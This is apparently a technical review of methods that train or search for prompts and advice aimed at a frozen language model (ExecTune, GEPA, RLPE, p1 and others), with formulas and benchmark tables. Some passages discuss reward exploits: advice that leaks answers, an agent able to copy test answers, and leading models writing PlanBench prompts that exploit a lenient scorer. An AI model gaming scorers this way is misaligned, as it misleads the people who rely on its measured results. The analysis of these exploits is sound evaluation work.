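α(s) = E[ q(s, z) ]

They assume that whenever execution succeeds, the frozen model behaves exactly like a stronger, more expensive model. They then prove that the combined system's expected reward falls short of the stronger model's by at most

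2 · H · R_max · E[ 1 − α(s) ]

where H is the number of steps and R_max is the highest reward per step. For a one-step task scored 0 or 1, an executability of 0.9 means a shortfall of at most 0.2.

In the experiments, "success" means a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, so executability is just accuracy with advice, and the theorem is less informative than it looks. Lingam and colleagues claim that advisor-style training improves the advice in isolation, but Asawa and colleagues already train on the frozen model's accuracy. The two methods differ in how training starts and in what the score includes besides accuracy.

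ExecTune starts with a strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which writes a strategy for each training problem. The frozen model tries the strategy, and if it fails, the strong model revises it. The agent learns to imitate the strategies that worked. GRPO then trains it on the score

valid · ( R + β + γJ − κ · max(0, R₀ − R) )

Here "valid" is 1 if the strategy is in the required format and 0 otherwise. R is the frozen model's score with the strategy and R₀ is its score without one, so the last term penalizes a strategy that lowers the score. J is another language model's rating of the strategy, which is 0 if the strategy reveals the final answer. The constants β, γ and κ set the size of each part.

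Suppose β is 0.1, γ is 0.2, κ is 0.5 and J is 0.8. Useful advice that leads to a correct answer scores 1.26. Advice that spoils an answer the frozen model would have got right scores −0.24, while advice on a question it gets wrong either way scores 0.26. But R₀ is about the same for every attempt at one question, so the penalty mostly widens the gap between good and bad attempts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels much of that. The rating also does little to discourage copying. Advice that gives away a correct answer still scores 1.1, far more than advice that doesn't give the answer away but leads to a wrong one. Lingam and colleagues mention an additional penalty as an option.

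They tested the method with Qwen3-1.7B as the agent. The frozen model was Claude 3.5 Haiku for math and the older Claude 3 Haiku for programming. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| System | GSM8K (school math) | KodCode (programming) | HumanEval (programming, not used in training) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 73.4 | 47.5 | 71.4 |
| Frozen model alone | 70.9 | 68.7 | 73.2 |
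| With untrained agent | 73.5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Imitation only | 81.1 | 76.7 | 84.2 |
| Advisor-style training | 84.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| ExecTune | 93.6 | 84.0 | 91.5 |

Advice from the untrained agent did no harm here. On GSM8K, the agent was better at solving the problems than the model it advised, so its advice may have contained much of the solution even without the final answer. KodCode is better evidence for steering, because the agent alone solved fewer than half of the problems but raised the frozen model's score by 15 points. No version combines imitation with the plain score, so it is hard to tell how much the more complicated score contributed.

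### Other tasks and other frozen models

Asawa and colleagues tested whether a specialized advisor hurts performance on tasks it wasn't trained for. They gave GPT-4o mini problems from MATH-500, a standard math benchmark, with advice from the review-length advisor or the math-solutions advisor. The model's accuracy was essentially the same as without advice. The review-length advisor also made no clear difference to a GPT-5 model's performance on math, Kalamang or a programming benchmark.

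A model solving a math problem can easily ignore advice about the length of a review, but advice that seems relevant is riskier. Polezhaev and colleagues trained one version of Caddie on questions that came with 20 passages to search. When they used it for research on the open web, it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B from 48.8% to 44.5%. A version trained with Wikipedia search left accuracy about the same, at 49.8%.

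An advisor trained for MATH-500 didn't significantly improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy, even after 20 passes. Asawa and colleagues suggest that the advisor had nothing to learn about math that the frozen model didn't already know. This fits the larger gains on private preferences and an obscure language, where the frozen model lacked specific information that the advisor could learn from the training scores.

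An advisor trained with a model from one family can also help a model from another, though usually less. The review-length advisor, trained with GPT-4o mini, raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score from 0.433 to 0.836, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.94 with the same advisor. Agrawal and colleagues likewise found that advisors moved between Gemini and Claude helped, but less than advisors trained for the model they were advising. Models other than Qwen can also serve as the advisor. With Llama 3.1 8B in that role, GPT-4o mini's Kalamang score rose from 33.2 to 42.5.

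### Advice for every question or one prompt for all

User preferences are a nearly ideal case for advice on each question, because the right instruction depends on the user. On other tasks, the advantage over a static prompt can be much smaller. Agrawal and colleagues compared prompts from GEPA with an advisor trained by GRPO on BFCL-v3. Gemini scored 59.4% with the prompt and 61.4% with the advisor, while Claude scored 58.0% and 58.9%. On four other benchmarks, the GEPA prompts lowered both models' average scores by about two points, while the advisor left them slightly above the scores without advice.

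The same researchers added a second training signal for the advisor. A language model reviews failed runs and suggests better advice. The advisor learns from these suggestions mainly where its original advice seems to have affected the frozen model's response. This raised the BFCL-v3 scores to 67.8% for Gemini and 63.1% for Claude.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives an example of what a static prompt can miss. In a simulated online shop, a small frozen model often bought the right product in the wrong size or color. A general instruction to click every required option didn't help. Naming the exact button, such as the size button labelled "x-large", raised the score by 8.9 points out of 100. A simple program could have copied the options from the shopping request, so the most useful part of the advice required no learning.

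Koyluoglu trained the advisor by imitation. A language model with access to the graded answers chose advice that would have helped, and the advisor learned to predict that advice from the question alone. For a commercial finance agent, the advice raised the share of grading criteria met from 52.9% to 56.6%. Adding reinforcement learning did not improve this further.

Imitation still requires many runs of the frozen model to find out what works, but reinforcement learning usually requires more. The 32,000 calls calculated earlier match the Kalamang advisor's training. The tax advisor had only 75 examples, but it went through them 40 times with eight attempts per example each time, which produced 24,000 revised answers. Software repair needs more computation per attempt, because one attempt can take up to 40 steps.

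If the model's weights are available, training it directly works better than training an advisor. Asawa and colleagues tested this on Kalamang with Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 31.2 before training. Training it directly raised the score to 42.4. Keeping it frozen and training a 3-billion-parameter advisor raised the score to 39.0, which is about 70% of the gain from direct training.

Running the advisor for every question adds an expense that Singhal and colleagues avoid with RLPE's static prompts. In Koyluoglu's finance test, advice raised the average cost of a query by 23%, from $0.93 to $1.14, and the time from 214 to 257 seconds. One call to an 8-billion-weight model costs very little, so most of the increase in cost probably came from additional work by the finance agent. At its own high-effort setting, the agent cost $1.81 per query and met slightly fewer of the criteria (56.0%).

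## Prompting policies: learning from written criticism

A language model can also improve a static prompt without any training, by reading what went wrong with the current prompt and revising it. Written feedback can identify the mistake in a wrong answer, which a score cannot do, so this kind of search may need fewer calls to the frozen model. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) describes the version that researchers most often compare with trained agents.

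### How GEPA revises prompts

GEPA starts with one prompt, a set of training questions and a separate set of validation questions. It repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of runs:

1. GEPA picks one of the prompts it has kept so far.
2. The frozen model tries three training questions with that prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the frozen model's reasoning and answers, the scores, and any written feedback from the scorer, such as a program's error message. It then writes a revised prompt.
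4. The frozen model tries the same three questions with the revised prompt. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision.
5. If the score improves, GEPA keeps the revised prompt and scores it on all the validation questions.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. The model that does the task can also write the revisions.

The instructions for step 3 call for putting specialized facts about the task into the prompt, since the frozen model may not have them later. One of the test systems answers questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. Its original prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version explains that the second search should find what the first missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider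 region, the model should search for the region.

In step 1, GEPA could simply pick the prompt with the best average, but then it might spend its whole budget on small changes to one idea. It instead looks at which prompts do best on each validation question. Suppose it has three prompts and four questions:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
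| A | right | right | right | wrong | 0.75 |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | 0.50 |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | 0.50 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. A is among the best prompts on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. GEPA keeps B because something in it solves question 4. On four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score from 48.8 to 61.3, while always revising the prompt with the best average raised it only to 54.9.

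GEPA uses most of its runs for validation. In the Wikipedia task, proposing and testing a revision takes six runs, but validating each revision it keeps takes another 300. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per task, compared with 32,000 calls for the Kalamang advisor. With GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average over six tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, and the six searches cost $86 in total. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO training of the model's weights by an average of six points.

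GEPA improves whatever score it is given. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to look for harmful prompts, and found one that lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 competition math problems from 76% to 10%. The prompt mixed normal instructions with facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most of the model's responses then ended with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer. A reader could find the prompt odd without guessing how much it lowers accuracy.

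### Training a prompt writer on scores alone

Before building agents that use written criticism, researchers trained agents to write prompts without showing them the frozen model's mistakes. *PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) used PPO with a KL penalty to train Google's PaLM 2-S to rewrite a human-written prompt. The agent received only that prompt and a general request to improve it. Its prompts were readable, unlike most of RLPrompt's. Kong and colleagues attribute this readability to the KL penalty and to starting with a capable language model.

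On GSM8K's school math problems, PRewrite raised the accuracy of a frozen PaLM 2-S from 29.9% to 53.6%. The original prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which left plenty of room for improvement. The agent changed it to "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION." With the larger PaLM 2-L, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 83.8%, about the same as the 83.9% from Promptbreeder, an evolutionary search. On movie reviews, where the original prompt already scored 96.3%, PRewrite gained only 0.3 points.

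In *PRL*, Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to write prompts for a frozen copy of the same model. They rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers. During training, the agent began to put worked examples in its prompts, although the reward didn't specifically encourage this. For movie reviews, it generated "The acting was superb, and the plot was engaging" as an example of a positive review.

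PRL's prompts averaged 82.1% over seven classification tasks, compared with 81.1% for the best evolutionary search and 78.3% for human-written instructions. Much of the gain over human-written instructions came from testing many of the agent's prompts on validation data and keeping the best, since the average without this selection was 79.5%.

### A store of prompts and criticism

Sayana and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with the kind of feedback that GEPA uses. Their agent is Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, and the frozen model is the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent reads earlier prompts, scores and criticism from a store they call a contrastive experience buffer. A critic model writes this criticism by comparing the frozen model's answers to a few questions with the correct ones.

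The store begins with one scored and criticized prompt for each task. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task and draws a sample of entries from that task's part of the store.
2. The agent reads the task description and the sampled entries and writes several new prompts.
3. The frozen model answers questions with each new prompt, and each prompt's score is its average over those questions.
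4. The critic model describes what went wrong with each prompt.
5. The best new prompts enter the store, along with their scores and criticism.
6. GRPO updates the agent's weights using the scores of all the new prompts.

A prompt enters the store if its score r satisfies

r ≥ r_max − ε

where r_max is the best score in the current batch and ε is a tolerance. Suppose ε is 0.03 and four prompts score 0.82, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. The first two enter the store. If the best prompt in the next batch scores only 0.60, it also enters, although the rule has just rejected a prompt that scored 0.70. Every batch therefore adds at least one prompt, however bad the batch is.

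Sayana and colleagues describe the store as containing both successes and failures, so that the agent can compare them. But the rule keeps out the worst prompts of each batch, so the stored failures are mostly wrong answers under fairly good prompts, plus bad prompts from weak batches. A larger tolerance would admit more bad prompts for comparison.

In GEPA, criticism affects only the text of the next prompt. The reinforcement-learning agent also uses the scores to learn which revisions work, so in principle it can get better at using criticism.

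### Turning rounds of revision into trained behavior

The store spreads revision over the whole of training. The agent writes only once per step, but it starts from prompts and criticism saved from earlier steps. It could instead revise its prompt several times within each step, reading new criticism each time and receiving a score only at the end. Each revision would then have to wait for the frozen model's answers to the previous one and, as with EAGLE's edits, it would be hard to tell which revisions had helped.

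Sayana and colleagues argue that this "amortizes" the revisions, meaning that the agent makes them during training and doesn't need to repeat them later. Once its weights have absorbed the lessons in the criticism, it should be able to write a good prompt in one attempt with an empty store.

Their appendix supports part of this argument with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For the best prompt a*, the task c, its data D and the store B, they propose that

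I(a*; c, D, B) ≫ I(a*; c, D)

In other words, the store supplies a lot of extra information about the best prompt. A weaker version, with "at least as much" in place of "much more", is always true because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. The appendix assumes the stronger version without deriving it.

Whether the stronger version can be true depends on what counts as known. Suppose eight prompts are equally likely to be the best, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. The task, the data and the frozen model's behavior together determine which prompt is best. If the model's behavior counts as known, the task and data already supply all 3 bits and the store adds none. The store still saves computation in that case, because it records the results of runs that someone would otherwise have to repeat. If the behavior counts as unknown, the store adds information, though how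 much depends on which prompts it contains and whether the criticism is accurate. Neither version implies a particular reduction in training steps, because the agent might not use the information well.

A more practical problem with the claim about writing good prompts with an empty store is that no step in the algorithm trains the agent to do this. Suppose the store contains prompt A and the criticism that the frozen model trusted a faulty argument. The agent reads both and writes prompt B, which adds a warning and scores higher. GRPO then makes B more likely when the agent reads A and its criticism. This may also make B more likely when the agent reads only the task, but the agent could instead learn to copy the best prompt in its input and make small changes, which would be useless with an empty store.

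The method that Sayana and colleagues say they approximate does include such a step. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, have a model attempt a task, read feedback, write a reflection and try again. They reinforce the attempts and the reflection, and then train the model to reproduce successful second attempts from the task alone, using the loss

L = −E[ 1(r₂ > 0) · log π(y₂ | x) ]

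Here x is the task, y₂ is the second attempt and r₂ is its score. The term 1(r₂ > 0) is 1 if the attempt earned any reward and 0 otherwise, so the model imitates only attempts that succeeded at least partly. The input leaves out the reflection, so the model has to learn to produce these attempts without it. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) similarly removes written experience from the input and trains a model to repeat the actions that experience had prompted.

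Shi and colleagues trained the model that does the task, not a separate agent. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle whose rules the model had to work out, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.87 out of 1 with their method, compared with 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model scored only 0.20, compared with 0.04, so the benefit evidently varies a lot between models. These gains include the effect of reflecting and retrying as well as the final imitation step.

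Sayana and colleagues used training mainly to discover a good static prompt for each task. They used validation data to pick the best stage of training and the ten best prompts from that stage, then reported those prompts' average test score. They didn't test their agent with an empty store or on a task it hadn't trained on.

An agent is more useful if it can also write prompts for new tasks. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to do this. The agent reads examples from a task and writes an instruction in a single pass, and a frozen model then uses the instruction to label other examples from that task. The agent trains on many tasks so that it can write prompts for new ones without a separate search for each, which Xiao and colleagues estimate takes 100 to 1,000 model calls.

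### Results on three reasoning tasks

The reasoning tests come from *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of tasks meant to be difficult for current models. In Disambiguation QA, the model identifies what a pronoun refers to. In Dyck Languages, it finds the first mistake in a step-by-step attempt to process a sequence of brackets. In Web of Lies, each person either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model works out which people are lying.

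GEPA and the agent started from the same prompts. The table shows percentages of correct answers with 95% confidence intervals:

| Task | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disambiguation QA | 57.1 ± 17 | 63.9 ± 17 | 65.4 ± 16 |
| Dyck Languages | 63.3 ± 13 | 79.2 ± 8 | 91.3 ± 6 |
| Web of Lies | 52.5 ± 8 | 67.5 ± 9 | 90.1 ± 7 |

The intervals are wide because Dyck Languages and Web of Lies had fewer than 50 test questions, and Disambiguation QA had even fewer. The agent's lead over GEPA is statistically significant on Dyck Languages and Web of Lies, but its 1.5-point lead on Disambiguation QA could easily be chance.

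The largest lead, on Web of Lies, came from an agent that didn't use the store, so reading stored criticism can't explain it. On the other two tasks, Sayana and colleagues trained the agent both ways:

| Task | Score without store | Score with store | Steps without store | Steps with store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyck Languages | 88.7 | 91.3 | 195 | 102 |
| Disambiguation QA | 62.5 | 65.4 | 180 | 75 |

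The store added less than three points on each task, well within the uncertainty. Without it, the agent still beat GEPA by 9.5 points on Dyck Languages but scored slightly below GEPA on Disambiguation QA. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from reinforcement learning, and the criticism seems mainly to speed up training.

The speed-up, measured in training steps, was 1.9 times on Dyck Languages and 2.4 times on Disambiguation QA. The reduction in computation is probably smaller, since each step with the store also requires a model to write criticism and the agent to read more text. In the abstract, Sayana and colleagues also claim better sample efficiency than GEPA, but they don't report how many runs GEPA used. GEPA might have caught up with more runs, or it might already have used far fewer than the agent.

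### From an expert persona to a checking procedure

Sayana and colleagues describe the Dyck Languages prompt as changing from an expert persona into an algorithm. A short example shows why a strict procedure helps. Suppose the input is "([])" and the attempt under review goes like this:

| Step | Bracket | Stack in the attempt | Correct stack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | ( | ( | ( |
| 4 | [ | ([ | ([ |
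| 5 | ] | empty | ( |
| 6 | ) | empty | empty |

The stack is the list of brackets still open. Steps 1 and 2 only introduce the method and the empty stack. The first mistake is in step 5, which empties the stack when it should close the square bracket and leave the round one open. A model that misses this mistake may wrongly answer step 6, where there is nothing left to close.

The starting prompt described the frozen model as "an expert in formal languages" verifying the attempt, and it scored 63%. By step 50 of training, the prompt required the model to process the input independently and compare its own stack with the attempt's. It also gave a formula for matching each bracket with a numbered step. This version scored 82%. The final prompt, from step 120, scored 91%. It required the model to copy the original input first and take every bracket from there, and it warned that the attempt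 might contain brackets that weren't in the input.

The prompt changed less than this summary suggests. The starting prompt already required the model to keep its own stack, work through the input one bracket at a time and compare the results, and the final prompt still begins by calling the model an expert. Training seems to have made existing instructions more explicit and repeated the important ones, which evidently made a difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

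GEPA's prompt for the task also requires an independent stack and calls it "the source of truth". Sayana and colleagues attribute the agent's higher score to its stronger warnings against trusting the attempt, but they didn't test the warnings separately. Other differences, such as the answer format, could also matter. When there is no mistake, GEPA's prompt requires "No mistakes" and the agent's requires "No", which a strict answer checker might score differently.

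The Web of Lies prompt became narrower as it improved. The final version tells the model to start with someone whose honesty is known, then look for a statement about a group containing that person and two others whose relationship is known. In the prompt's example, Dallas tells the truth, and so does exactly one of Marlon and Disha. Ryan says that only one of the three tells the truth, but two do, so Ryan is lying. The model then uses this result to solve the next group.

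This works well on puzzles built as a chain of such groups, but other puzzles may not have that form. The starting prompt and GEPA's prompt both allow the answer "unknown" for a person whose status can't be determined, but the agent's final prompt omits this option. GEPA's prompt also includes a more general method, in which the model assumes someone is honest and looks for a contradiction. The agent's prompt scored higher on this benchmark but might do worse on other logic puzzles.

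### Tool use, transfer and cost

Sayana and colleagues also tested the agent on τ-bench, in which a model handles customer requests by looking up and changing records in a database. They removed the simulated customer and put all the necessary details in the first message, so the model didn't have to ask questions. None of these runs used the store.

| Domain | Starting prompt | GEPA | Trained agent |
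| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 73.9 | 82.6 | 91.3 |
| Airline | 65.3 | 79.2 | 83.3 |

The retail scores match 17, 19 and 21 successes out of 23 tasks, so the agent probably leads GEPA by two tasks. The airline lead of about four points would be one task out of 24.

The starting retail prompt already contained the instruction to put all the items for an exchange in one list, because the exchange tool works only once per order, although Sayana and colleagues include this among the useful procedures they credit the agent with discovering. The starting airline prompt likewise included a procedure for upgrading a basic economy ticket first and then changing its flights in a separate call. The final airline prompt extends this procedure to every change that involves both cabin and flights. It also adds descriptions of each tool and a rule to keep looking up reservations until one matches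 the request exactly. Better organization and emphasis may account for much of the gain.

To test transfer, Sayana and colleagues used the Dyck Languages prompts with two other Gemini models. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 47.5% with the smaller Flash-Lite and from 72.5% to 80.0% with the larger Pro, compared with 63% to 91% for Flash. The Flash-Lite and Pro scores are consistent with a 40-question test, in which case the models gained two and three correct answers. Sayana and colleagues suggest that Flash-Lite isn't capable enough to follow the procedure, but that wouldn't explain why Pro, the strongest of the three, scored 11 points below Flash with the same prompts. The prompts were probably fitted in part to Flash's particular mistakes.

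GEPA's prompts transferred better in its own tests. Prompts it developed with Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts developed with GPT-4.1 mini itself. But the tasks were different, so this doesn't show that searching for prompts produces more portable ones than training an agent does.

Flash with the trained prompt also beat Pro with its starting prompt, by 91% to 72.5%. Someone with many Dyck Languages problems could therefore get better answers from the cheaper model. For a small number of problems, the saving might not cover the cost of training the agent.

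## RLPE: learning to write a prompt from observed failures

RLPE's agent writes a prompt after reading the frozen model's own mistakes, rather than a critic model's account of them. Singhal and colleagues, who published RLPE in October 2026, wanted to copy human prompt engineers, who look through a model's answers, spot the mistakes and write instructions to prevent them.

### Ten attempts in, one prompt out

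The agent is Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. The frozen model during training is gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights. It runs at low reasoning effort, so it reasons only briefly before answering.

The agent reads the frozen model's ten marked answers, the model's reasoning, and the correct answer to each question. The frozen model produced its answers with a baseline prompt that usually adds little or nothing to the question. The agent's static prompt has to work for the whole benchmark, but the reward is accuracy on those same ten questions. A prompt in the wrong format gets a reward of −0.1 and is not tested.

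The agent therefore sees the correct answers to the questions that determine its reward. It could copy them into the prompt and score nearly 100%, and nothing in the reward discourages this. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) measured how much this kind of exposure can help by having GPT-5 revise a prompt for deciding whether courtroom statements are hearsay. Accuracy on 64 test questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when GPT-5 worked from other questions, and to 95.3% when it worked from the test questions. RLPE's prompts also raise accuracy on questions the agent hasn't seen, so the agent must have learned something more general.

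Singhal and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of three benchmarks. Each run took 9 to 14 hours on five Nvidia B200 chips.

### Choosing questions that a prompt can affect

A question that the frozen model solves with every prompt, or with none, adds the same amount to every prompt's score, so it doesn't affect GRPO's comparison of the prompts. If eight of the ten questions are like this, only the other two can show which prompt is better.

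RLPE's filter keeps the questions that a few strong prompts help with more than a few weak ones do. It uses only five or six runs with each set of prompts, so chance can easily affect the result. If the frozen model has a 50% chance of solving a question whatever the prompt, the strong prompts will still do better 38% of the time over five runs, and the useless question will stay in the training set. The filter can also discard questions that would be helped only by a kind of prompt that hasn't been tried.

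Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate luck from real differences between prompts. Suppose there are N prompts and the frozen model answers one question M times with each. If pₙ is prompt n's true chance of producing a correct answer, and p̄ is the average of these chances, the expected variance of the measured scores is

(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term comes from randomness in the answers and shrinks as M grows. The second comes from real differences between the prompts. With two prompts whose true chances are 0.6 and 0.4 and two answers each, the first term is 0.06 and the second is 0.01, so the measured scores differ mostly by luck. With 32 answers each, the first term falls below 0.004.

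Adding more questions also reduces the effect of luck, but it can hide real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves an algebra problem 80% of the time and a geometry problem 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Both prompts average 60% over the two problems, so training has no difference in average score to reinforce.

Gao and colleagues' experiments with AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, fit this account. They used Qwen3-4B as the agent and a separate copy as the frozen model. Training on all 30 problems from 2024 left the reward flat. They then looked for small sets of problems on which different prompts had the most different true scores, and trained on those sets alone:

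| Training problems from AIME 2024 | Accuracy on AIME 2025 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 47.0 |
| All 30 | 47.2 |
| Four selected | 48.2 |
| Two selected (two different pairs) | 54.0 and 50.1 |
| One selected (two different problems) | 47.8 and 45.0 |

The prompt from the better pair also helped on three other sets of competition problems and with a larger Qwen model. With only one problem, the agent learned to write prompts that suited just that problem. The gain depends on the frozen model. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair added only 1.4 points.

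On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact requirements such as word counts, accuracy rose with the number of training questions, from 35.0% before training to 35.7% with four questions, 37.4% with 16 and 39.5% with all 64. A prompt that helps with one formatting requirement tends to help with others, so averaging across questions doesn't hide its advantage.

RLPE keeps about 1,000 questions per benchmark, far more than p1, but its filter keeps questions that the same few strong prompts help with, so it probably also removes some of the conflicts between questions. Its rewards are still noisy. If the frozen model answers each of the ten questions once and gets half of them right, the standard deviation from chance is about 16 percentage points. The agent can still learn because training averages over thousands of prompts.

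### How the prompts compare

Singhal and colleagues tested the agents on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and on PlanBench, in which the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks. On each benchmark, the agent read ten batches of ten attempts and wrote a prompt for each batch. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, two leading models from July 2026, also wrote prompts from the same instructions.

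GEPA and TextGrad both used GPT-5.6 Sol to revise a prompt repeatedly and kept the version that scored highest on the full validation set. In TextGrad, a language model criticizes the current prompt's failures and uses that criticism to edit the prompt.

The table shows the frozen model's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten prompts for the agents and the two leading models. Some figures for the baseline and the untrained agent come from subtracting reported gains.

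| Source of the prompt | Enigmata | BIG-Bench Extra Hard | PlanBench | JustLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 34.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 | 48.4 |
| Untrained agent | 40.3 | 19.7 | 22.3 | 50.0 |
| RLPE | 51.6 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 53.0–54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.8 | 23.0 | 43.5 | 59.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.4 | 22.2 | 58.1 | 55.4 |
| GEPA | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 50.8 | 65.5 |
| TextGrad | below 51.6 | below 27.5 | 51.5 | 58.4 |

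The small agent beat both leading models on Enigmata and BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but it had practiced by writing thousands of prompts for this frozen model and these kinds of questions, while the leading models had no practice. JustLogic, a test of logical deduction, is a better measure of general skill because none of the agents trained on it. All three trained agents scored higher there than the untrained agent, but the smallest gain, 3.0 points, could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored clearly higher than all three. GEPA, which had 4,900 JustLogic questions to search over and another 490 for choosing the final prompt, scored higher still.

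Some of RLPE's gain may come from making the frozen model think longer. Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b gained roughly 10 to 15 points or more from a higher reasoning-effort setting. With reasoning effort still set to low, RLPE's prompts gained 16.8 points over the baseline on Enigmata and 12.2 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A prompt that demands every intermediate step could have much the same effect as raising the setting. Singhal and colleagues didn't test the prompts at a higher setting, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain there.

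The PlanBench scorer used for training accepts any plan that works, however long. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 often wrote prompts telling the frozen model to put every block on the table and then rebuild the stacks. One of these prompts included the line "extra moves cost nothing." RLPE's agent never found this method, although it was trained with the same scorer.

Singhal and colleagues call the method an exploit, but they had told the prompt writers that a plan didn't have to be the shortest. For the final comparison, they switched to a version that accepts only shortest plans. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 23.0 points, Claude Opus 5's by 20.3 and RLPE's by 15.9, but Claude Opus 5 remained well ahead.

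### Other frozen models

The Enigmata agent also wrote prompts for five frozen models that it hadn't trained with. It read each model's attempts first, so it could adapt to that model.

The average gain was 12.3 points for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family as the training model, and 1.2 points for GPT-5 nano. The other three models did worse on average than with the baseline prompt, with losses of 1.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 3.4 for Gemma 4 26B. Results varied a lot between prompts. The best of the ten for GPT-5 nano gained 8.5 points, and the best for Gemma gained 2.8. These figures somewhat overstate how good the prompts are, because choosing the highest test score also selects for luck, but they suggest that it is worth trying several prompts on validation questions before using one.

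Moving finished prompts between models gives similarly mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts optimized for one of 11 models lowered the others' accuracy by 1.4% on average. In Lesort and colleagues' chess experiments, a prompt optimized for one model, Jev 1.13, improved all seven others.

These losses are surprising, since RLPE's agent sees the new model's mistakes. They suggest that the agent partly writes whatever worked for gpt-oss-20b, regardless of what it reads. For example, a demand for thorough reasoning can add little for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had up to 32,000 tokens for thinking in this test. Training an agent that doesn't see any attempts would check this directly. Singhal and colleagues don't report this test, but p1's agent improved its prompts without reading any attempts.

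### Revising a prompt

RLPE's agent trains only on writing prompts from scratch. To find out whether it could also revise them, Singhal and colleagues gave it ten prompts by the untrained agent, each with ten new attempts that the frozen model had made using that prompt. They gave the same material to the other models:

| Reviser | Gain on Enigmata (points) | Gain on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (points) |
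| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained agent | not stated | 1.3 |
| RLPE | 9.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.2 |

Although the agent had never practiced revision, its revisions raised the average score on Enigmata by 9.6 points, from 40.3% to about 49.9%. This was slightly below the 51.6% it reached by writing prompts from scratch. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, its revisions reached about 24.4%, compared with 27.5% from scratch. The agent may have been replacing much of the old prompt with what it would have written anyway, and starting from the old prompt seems to have made its results slightly worse. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both did slightly better on BIG-Bench Extra Hard by revising than by writing from scratch.

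When the agent revised its own prompts, it gained less than three points on every benchmark. So did the other models, except that the untrained agent gained about nine points on PlanBench, where its first prompts were weak and one of the ten was unusable.

A lack of new information can't fully explain these small gains, because RLPE's agent reads ten new attempts with their verdicts and correct answers. By contrast, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, studied models that reconsidered their own answers without new information. On multiple-choice math questions, the accuracy of five models changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points, while human volunteers improved from 83% to 88%. All five models got worse at estimating the ratings that went with movie reviews.

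Ten attempts may still be too few to show what is left to fix. A mistake that affects 5% of questions has a 60% chance of not appearing in a batch of ten. The agent may also have run out of useful changes it can make to the prompt, or the remaining questions may be too hard for the frozen model with any prompt.

Practice at revising can make an agent's second round of revision more useful. In *Write, Execute, Refine*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with 4 billion weights to revise "skills", short written procedures that help a frozen GPT-4o use software tools. Training has three phases, and after each one they keep the revised skills with which GPT-4o succeeded in one run and failed in another on the same task. The agent then practices revising those skills and can compare the two runs.

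After two rounds of revision, GPT-4o completed 69.4% of the tool-use tasks when the agent had gone through only the first training phase, and 76.6% when it had gone through all three phases. With the original skills, GPT-4o completed 67.3% of tasks. When the fully trained agent revised the skills, that rose to 70.7% after one round and 76.6% after two, then fell to 75.3% after three. The second round added more than the first. The drop in the third amounts to only about two of the 150 test tasks, but the results give no reason to run a third round.

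Another round thus seems most valuable when the existing prompt is weak or when the agent has trained on similar prompts. Otherwise, it might be better to use the same calls to write several prompts from scratch and test them, though Singhal and colleagues didn't compare the two approaches.
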